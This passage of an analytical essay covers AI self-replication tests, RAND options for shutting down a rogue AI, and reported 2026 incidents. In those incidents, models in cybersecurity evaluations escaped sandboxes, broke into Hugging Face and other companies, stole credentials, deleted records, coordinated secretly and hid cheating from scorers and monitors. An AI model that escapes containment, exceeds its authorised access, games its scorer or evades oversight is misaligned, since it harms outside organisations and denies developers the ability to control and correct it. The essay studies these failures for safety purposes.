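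How much this matters depends on how capable open models are. The December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK government's AI Security Institute cites outside data that put these models four to eight months behind the best closed ones.

### Tests of self-replication

The UK AI Security Institute has tested whether AI models have the skills they would need to copy themselves across the internet. Its set of 20 tests, called RepliBench, covers four stages: getting hold of a model's weights, getting computing power, copying the model onto it, and staying there. In one test, a model has to buy computing power from a cloud provider, and in another it has to pass the identity checks that financial companies run on new customers.

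On 11 of the 20 tests, the best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time. By the summer of 2025, two models succeeded more than 60 per cent of the time. They did best at the early stages, such as getting money and computing power, and had more trouble copying themselves and keeping their access.

The UK AI Security Institute considered these models unlikely to succeed in real conditions. The tests are simplified, and in a real attempt a model would have to complete several stages in a row undetected. Suppose it had a 60 per cent chance of passing each of four independent stages. It would complete all four only 13 per cent of the time, so it would need about eight attempts on average to produce one copy. To keep spreading, each copy would have to do the same before someone removed it. The Institute also had no evidence at that point of a model trying to replicate without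 being asked.

Models have since improved at the stages they had difficulty with. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), a study by the Californian group Palisade Research, asked models to break into other computers and set up working copies there. Within a year, the success rate rose from 6 per cent for Claude Opus 4 to 81 per cent for Opus 4.6, and from zero for GPT-5 to 33 per cent for GPT-5.4. Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, copied itself across four machines on three continents after a single instruction, with no further human help.

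Jeffrey Ladish, the director of Palisade, said the world was rapidly approaching a point where "no one would be able to shut down a rogue AI." This claim goes well beyond his group's experiment, in which the target computers had deliberate security flaws and the researchers had told the models to copy themselves. Jamieson O'Reilly, a security specialist who did not take part, compared the test environments to "soft jelly," according to Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*. He said even a medium level of monitoring might make the results much less frightening, because sending 100 gigabytes across a company's network after every break-in would attract attention. He still thought the experiment was probably the first time an AI model had exploited flaws to copy itself onto a new server.

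Anthropic's study from October 2026 had similar limits. Models with fewer than 30 billion parameters struggled to complete the whole process, according to Reuters' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centers, Anthropic warns* (2026). The Chinese model GLM-5.2 and stronger models did complete it, but in simplified tests that left out some security steps, Reuters reports. Anthropic keeps its weights private and competes with companies that publish theirs, which is a reason to want other groups to repeat the work. But its results agree with Palisade's on the most important point, that the ability to self-replicate is no longer confined to closed models that a company can switch off.

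None of this shows whether an AI could keep spreading. For that to happen, each copy must produce more than one successor, on average, before somebody removes it. The tests measure how often an attempt succeeds on a weak target, but not how many weak targets a model would find on the real internet or how long it would stay on each one, which affect that average just as much.

### An opponent that adapts

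The attendee expected AI to be more adaptive than a worm, and Palisade's experiment somewhat supports this. Slammer could get in through only one flaw, so a machine with Microsoft's fix was permanently safe from it. Qwen used a different flaw on each machine it entered, so fixing any one flaw would have protected only one of those machines.

Adaptation also weakens content filtering, which depends on every copy looking the same. Moore and colleagues point out that if a worm changed its code for every machine it infected, filtering would work no better than blacklisting. In their simulation, this would cut defenders' time to respond from two hours to 20 minutes.

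Some defences, however, don't depend on recognising the attacker. A firewall that blocks all unexpected connections will block a new kind of attack as well as an old one, unless the attacker finds a flaw in the firewall itself. A defender may also be able to detect an AI by the many gigabytes of parameters and the large amount of computing power it would need wherever it ran, even if it varied its methods from one machine to the next.

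Defenders can also use AI to find flaws and write fixes before anyone exploits them. The history of worms suggests this will help less than it should. For four of the five worms, the fix already existed, but people were slow to install it. An AI that can write a fix in a minute won't make much difference to a hospital that takes two months to apply it, but automatic updates might.

The attendee also predicted that AI would be highly distributed, but this is harder for a very capable AI. A small model can run on a single machine, so removing one copy leaves the others unharmed, as with a worm. A very large model can run on many home computers only if each holds part of it, and they have to exchange data for every word it produces. In 2022 a research project called Petals ran a model with 176 billion parameters on volunteers' machines this way, but it produced only about one word a second.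 Losing a few machines could also stall such a model unless others held the same parts. For now, an AI that was both fast and very capable would have to run mostly in data centres, which people can find and unplug.

Progress in hardware and small models may change this. Separate copies might also make up for their individual weakness by working together, but they would have to communicate, and the obvious way to stop them would be to switch off the network.

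### Switching off the internet

Bostrom asked in 2014 where anyone would find the off switch to the entire internet, to make the point that there isn't one. Governments can cut off a single country, as Egypt's did for five days in 2011, but the internet as a whole has no central control.

In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025), a researcher at the American think tank RAND, considered how to counter an AI that had spread around the world, threatened humanity or the US government, and could survive without human maintainers. He limited himself to measures that the United States might be able to take alone, at short notice and with worldwide effect, and found three.

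One option is to explode nuclear weapons in space, which would send out electromagnetic pulses that can damage electronics on the ground. It would take 50 to 100 explosions to cover the mainland United States with a strong pulse, and about 150 to cover a tenth of the world's land. Even then, nobody knows how well it would work. A building with metal siding and no windows can weaken the pulse tenfold, so a data centre might be damaged less than the electricity grid that people rely on. Other nuclear powers could also mistake the explosions for the start of a war.

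The next is to shut down the internet, and Vermeer looked at three ways of doing it:

- The largest network operators could stop telling other networks how to reach them. This would make most of the internet unreachable, but many of these operators are outside the United States, and all or nearly all of them would have to act at once.
- The United States could shut down the root servers of the domain name system, the internet's address book. Twelve organisations run them, and nine are American. But other computers keep their own copies of the records, so most lookups would work for about another day, and an AI might not need names at all, because it could use numerical addresses.
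- People could physically disconnect the cables and the exchange points where networks meet. There are over 1,500 exchange points and about 600 undersea cables, counting those still planned. Vermeer thinks cutting all the connections in time would be impossible, though disabling the 10 or 20 busiest exchanges and some groups of cables could disrupt most traffic.

Even a successful shutdown of the internet would only contain the AI. Existing copies would keep running, and people would have to organise the search for them without the internet. The sites that disconnected themselves in 1988 faced a smaller version of this problem. A shutdown today would also disrupt banks, hospitals and power companies.

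Vermeer's last option is to release other AI programs against the rogue one. Some would multiply and use up the computing power it needed, and others would find and delete its copies. He regards this as speculative and warns that people could lose control of these programs as well. Something similar happened in August 2003, when somebody released a worm called Welchia that removed another worm, Blaster, from infected machines and installed Microsoft's fix. Welchia generated so much traffic that it disrupted the networks of the US Navy and Air Canada.

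Vermeer concludes that none of these options is likely to be reliable, that governments should plan together before a crisis, and that preventing such an AI from spreading is much more important than any response afterwards. This supports the attendee's view on recall more than his view on effort, because everything Vermeer recommends has to happen in advance. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025) likewise recommends that developers prepare rapid and flexible containment measures and that governments help protect model weights from theft.

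Even a government with a plan would need to know who or what was behind an attack. In *Infinite Potential*, another RAND project, participants played senior US officials responding to a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Identifying the culprit emerged as a key need because the international response depended on it. The United States took seven months to publicly blame North Korea for WannaCry.

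Vermeer's scenario is also close to the worst case. He left out local measures, such as cutting the power to a group of data centres, because they wouldn't work worldwide. He says they would probably be better than a nuclear pulse wherever people could identify specific targets. They are most promising against a large model, which can run in only a limited number of places. Even then, somebody has to know where it is running and have the authority to turn off the power. Local measures would do little against a small model that had spread to millions of homes.

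## What happened when AI systems left their test environments in 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI knew where its agents were running and had the authority to switch them off. But it didn't find out until 20 July that they had broken into another company's systems, and by then that company had already stopped them.

### The breach of Hugging Face

The victim was Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could hack, using a set of exercises called ExploitGym, and had turned off the filters that normally block such work. According to OpenAI (2026), the test environment had no direct connection to the internet. The models got out through a previously unknown flaw in another company's software.

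Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, dates the first signs of trouble to May and the attack on Hugging Face to the days after 8 July. METR and Redwood Research, two research groups OpenAI asked to investigate, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged about 70,000 messages on a board that OpenAI had never authorised. About 700 of them gradually joined the attack.

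OpenAI first said that the agents were looking for the solutions to the exercises. METR and Redwood concluded that the agents could already produce an answer to any exercise and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could fool it. The agents' goal was as narrow as that of Bostrom's paperclip maker, but they still broke into another company's computers to pursue it.

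Hugging Face noticed the attack first and ended it two days later with help from a Chinese open-weight model, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face its models were behind*, citing the Wall Street Journal. On 16 July, still not knowing who was responsible, Hugging Face disclosed the breach and said it had told law enforcement, The Record reports. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the attack had affected its data. One of OpenAI's monitoring tools raised an alert on 19 July, and the company publicly accepted responsibility on 21 July. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, adds that OpenAI learned of its role when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and heard that Hugging Face already had.

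OpenAI could have known much sooner that its models were breaking out of their test environments. It had missed or failed to act on several signs of this, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

Avcioglu (2026) reports in *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents* that the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production systems, took full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories. They also used four accounts on four other services. OpenAI said none of its own customers' data was affected.

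In late July OpenAI said its models had got into other accounts in "a small number of cases." By October it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Most of these incidents may have been minor, but the July count was clearly far from complete.

In a June case that became public later, an OpenAI agent got past the controls on a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent reached non-public files, but no patient records were found, according to The Hacker News' *OpenAI Agent Bypassed Australian Medicare Portal Controls to Access Non-Public Files* (2026).

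### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own tests, starting on 23 July. It found signs of trouble that day and stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations. By the next day it had identified three incidents, the earliest from April, among 141,006 test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says Anthropic told two of the affected organisations on 27 July. Neither had noticed anything. Anthropic was still trying to reach the third when it published the paper on 30 July.

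In each case, Anthropic had told the model that it was in a simulation with no internet access. Because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the outside company that built the tests, the machines were in fact online. The consequences differed:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. It took credentials and user data and deleted some records. It did this in four separate runs, and none of them stopped after recognising that the company was real.
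- Claude Mythos 5 put harmful software on a public registry. The registry's automatic checks removed it after about an hour, but by then 15 systems had run it, and the model had used one security firm's credentials to get into that firm's database.
- An unreleased research model broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that its target was real.

Anthropic at first considered these incidents closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, because the models kept describing the internet as part of the simulation in their written reasoning. It changed its mind in September, after rerunning the models from various points in the records with altered evidence. Mythos 5 mostly continued even when there were clearer signs that it was on the real internet, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now describes the model's reasoning as biased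 towards whatever let it continue, and its behaviour as reckless. The research model may have stopped by luck, since it kept attacking in most of the reruns.

Anthropic also disclosed a fourth incident, from January, which its first search had missed. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after finding that it could not abort its exercise. Nobody at Anthropic knew of this for about seven months. The company then searched 481 million records of its models' work and found nothing else as serious.

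The same outside company had built all four tests. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* treats this as a supply-chain problem in evaluations, and cites the site's earlier report of three breaches at three laboratories that shared one vendor. Meta and Google also had cases in 2026. A developer that outsources its testing to a specialist may get better tests, but if several developers choose the same specialist, one mistake can expose them all.

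### When the internet was allowed

The UK AI Security Institute ran into a different problem in July. It had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a cybersecurity test, again with the usual safeguards off. The model therefore had no containment to escape, but it was supposed to take only the actions that the testers had authorized. In 10 of 122 runs it took unauthorized actions, 19 in total. The Institute reported this itself on 4 August, so it must have noticed within weeks.

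That is 8 per cent of the runs, while the first three incidents Anthropic found involved six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. The tests were too different for a fair comparison, and the Institute may have counted milder actions. But a gap that large suggests that Anthropic's low figure is due more to the barriers around most of its tests than to the models' restraint.

### Pauses, repairs and a second escape

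On 18 August OpenAI said it had paused part of its training for two weeks and was introducing new security measures, including more use of AI models to watch other models. The measures would increase the computing needed for some kinds of training by an average of 20 per cent, according to Fortune (2026). The company said they were not a direct reaction to the Hugging Face breach, though the breach had made them more urgent.

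About a month later, a configuration error gave one of OpenAI's research models limited internet access. OpenAI says it contained the incident. It then paused training and internal use of its most capable models. ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the pause lasted 11 days, until 1 October. OpenAI did not announce its end until 23 October.

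During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents escaped from sandboxes, moved between systems, reached the live internet, and communicated with one another across barriers meant to keep them apart. OpenAI repaired the flaws the agents had used and barred internet access before it resumed training. According to ANI, the company said it had found no easy way for agents to get online without its monitors detecting it.

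This assurance is modest, because it allows for routes that take some effort and routes that the monitors would catch. On 22 October METR and Redwood said a pilot review earlier in the year had found several new weaknesses, one of which agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two groups it had since fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

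One of the flaws OpenAI found was in Brotli, a widely used program for compressing data. Its developers had corrected the underlying mistake in February, before anyone knew it was dangerous. But they had not released a new version, so, as with most of the worms, the fix had not reached the people who needed it.

Anthropic's pauses were more selective. It resumed its own cybersecurity evaluations after moving the riskiest ones to stronger sandboxes and adding a monitor that blocks escape attempts as they happen. It also paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. Most of this training had resumed by 31 August, but some environments were still awaiting human review, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Outside testers could start again once they agreed to new rules. They have to check before every evaluation that the environment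 is sealed, tell the model what it may and may not touch, and confirm that the exercise can be solved.

The last rule responds to a problem both companies had found. A test with no permitted solution rewards a model for looking for one that isn't permitted. In OpenAI's tests, 93 per cent of the exercises that agents discussed on their message board were among the hardest 22 per cent, some of which may have been impossible. Several of Anthropic's incidents also began when a model could not reach its intended target.

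Anthropic had also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy as part of a campaign that began in early April, before the July findings. Most teams had met their targets by early summer. The campaign tightened access to model weights and blocked outbound traffic from the company's computing clusters by default, but Anthropic writes that it overlooked evaluations.

### What better care would have changed

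OpenAI's September incident and all four of Anthropic's began with an incorrect setting. Checking whether a computer is online doesn't require a theory of superintelligence, and Anthropic believes that isolating the machines as intended would have prevented its incidents. These cases support Bostrom's claim that effort makes a difference. They also show that the effort has to cover the parts of the business where mistakes can happen, because 150 engineers working on security did not prevent a mistake in a part they weren't looking at.

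A developer's decisions about what to reward also seem to affect whether a model tries to escape. Anthropic deliberately trained a model in 80 environments where it was possible to cheat, then put it in simulations based partly on the summer's incidents. The model broke out of its simulated sandbox, attacked simulated companies and tampered with its own reward. The same model before this training did not behave nearly as badly, and neither did several of Anthropic's public models. This is better evidence than the incidents, because Anthropic could compare the model with and without the training.

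The Hugging Face breach is harder to blame on carelessness. OpenAI had sealed the environment except for one narrow channel for installing software, and the agents escaped through it. Developers can't repair a flaw they haven't found, but they can put a second barrier behind the first and watch for attempts to get through. OpenAI also had weeks of warning signs that it didn't act on. Confinement failed partly because the agents were capable and partly because nobody was paying enough attention.

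### Hundreds of agents

The man at the Royal Society had predicted an AI that was adaptive, emergent and distributed, and the Hugging Face breach is the best evidence so far for his prediction. OpenAI trains its agents to communicate, but nobody designed the message board or planned the attack. Unintended communication "rose sharply over the course of training," according to OpenAI's report. After one agent found a way into Hugging Face, hundreds of others used it within hours. Another agent assigned the work of hiding the cheating from the scorer.

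Still, the 700 agents were less independent than 700 separate attackers would be, because they were copies of a few models, chiefly one research prototype, and faced the same set of exercises. That made it easier for them to converge on one plan. Sharing models also made them easier to stop, since withdrawing a model disables every agent that runs on it. But agents can do damage without working together, as in Anthropic's incidents, each of which involved a single copy of Claude.

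### Confinement failed, but recall was still possible

All of these systems ran on hardware that the developers could switch off. After the July breach, OpenAI deactivated its research prototype, encrypted it and removed researchers' access to it, which nobody could have done to the Conficker worm. The model didn't copy itself to another machine in any of Anthropic's first three incidents. So in the 2026 cases confinement failed but the developers could still shut the systems down, and these cases don't show that an escaped AI can't be brought back under control.

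An off switch is useful only if someone knows there is a reason to use it. OpenAI discovered such a reason nine days after the intrusion at Hugging Face began, and Anthropic took about three months in one case and seven in another. In July, Hugging Face ended the attack itself by defending its own systems. Switching off a model also doesn't return stolen credentials or restore deleted records.

Developers may also lose the ability to recall a model. In August OpenAI warned that many other models, including open-source ones, would soon be as capable as those that attacked Hugging Face. Nobody could withdraw such a model once its weights were public. But Hugging Face defended itself with an open-weight model, so a rule against publishing capable models would also deprive defenders of such tools.

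### How far the cases generalise

Most of these models were running without the public versions' safeguards, because the testers wanted to know what the models could do at their worst. The testers had also asked them to hack. Anthropic later found that the filters on one of its public models would have blocked all three incidents it had studied in depth. The cases are therefore little guide to how often an ordinary customer's chatbot will attack someone, and are more useful for judging the risk inside AI companies, which have to run models with reduced safeguards to learn what those models can do.

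Newer models may behave better. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. But the newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. Anthropic is cautious about what they would do on the real internet, and its tests before release had not revealed the problem with Mythos 5.

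None of these systems was a superintelligence. Claude got into real companies by basic methods, such as exploiting weak passwords, and both AI companies' models left written reasoning that investigators could read afterwards. Even so, one of Anthropic's monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that none of the model's actions were real. Bostrom had worried about an AI that could talk its way past a human gatekeeper, and this much weaker system would have got past an automated one, apparently without trying to.

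The containment failures are more informative about superintelligence than the recoveries. An environment that could not hold these models would probably not hold a much more capable one. People did eventually catch these models, but that is little evidence that they would catch a system better at hiding what it did.

The public record is also limited to incidents that somebody noticed and chose to disclose. Manifold Security, an AI security company, has counted 59 public cases between July 2025 and September 2026 in which agents took harmful actions their operators had not intended. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* reports that the median time from the first action to disclosure was 70 days. Only 24 per cent of the disclosures fully explained the cause and 12 per cent named the exact model and version, so outsiders can rarely check whether a developer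 has fixed the cause.
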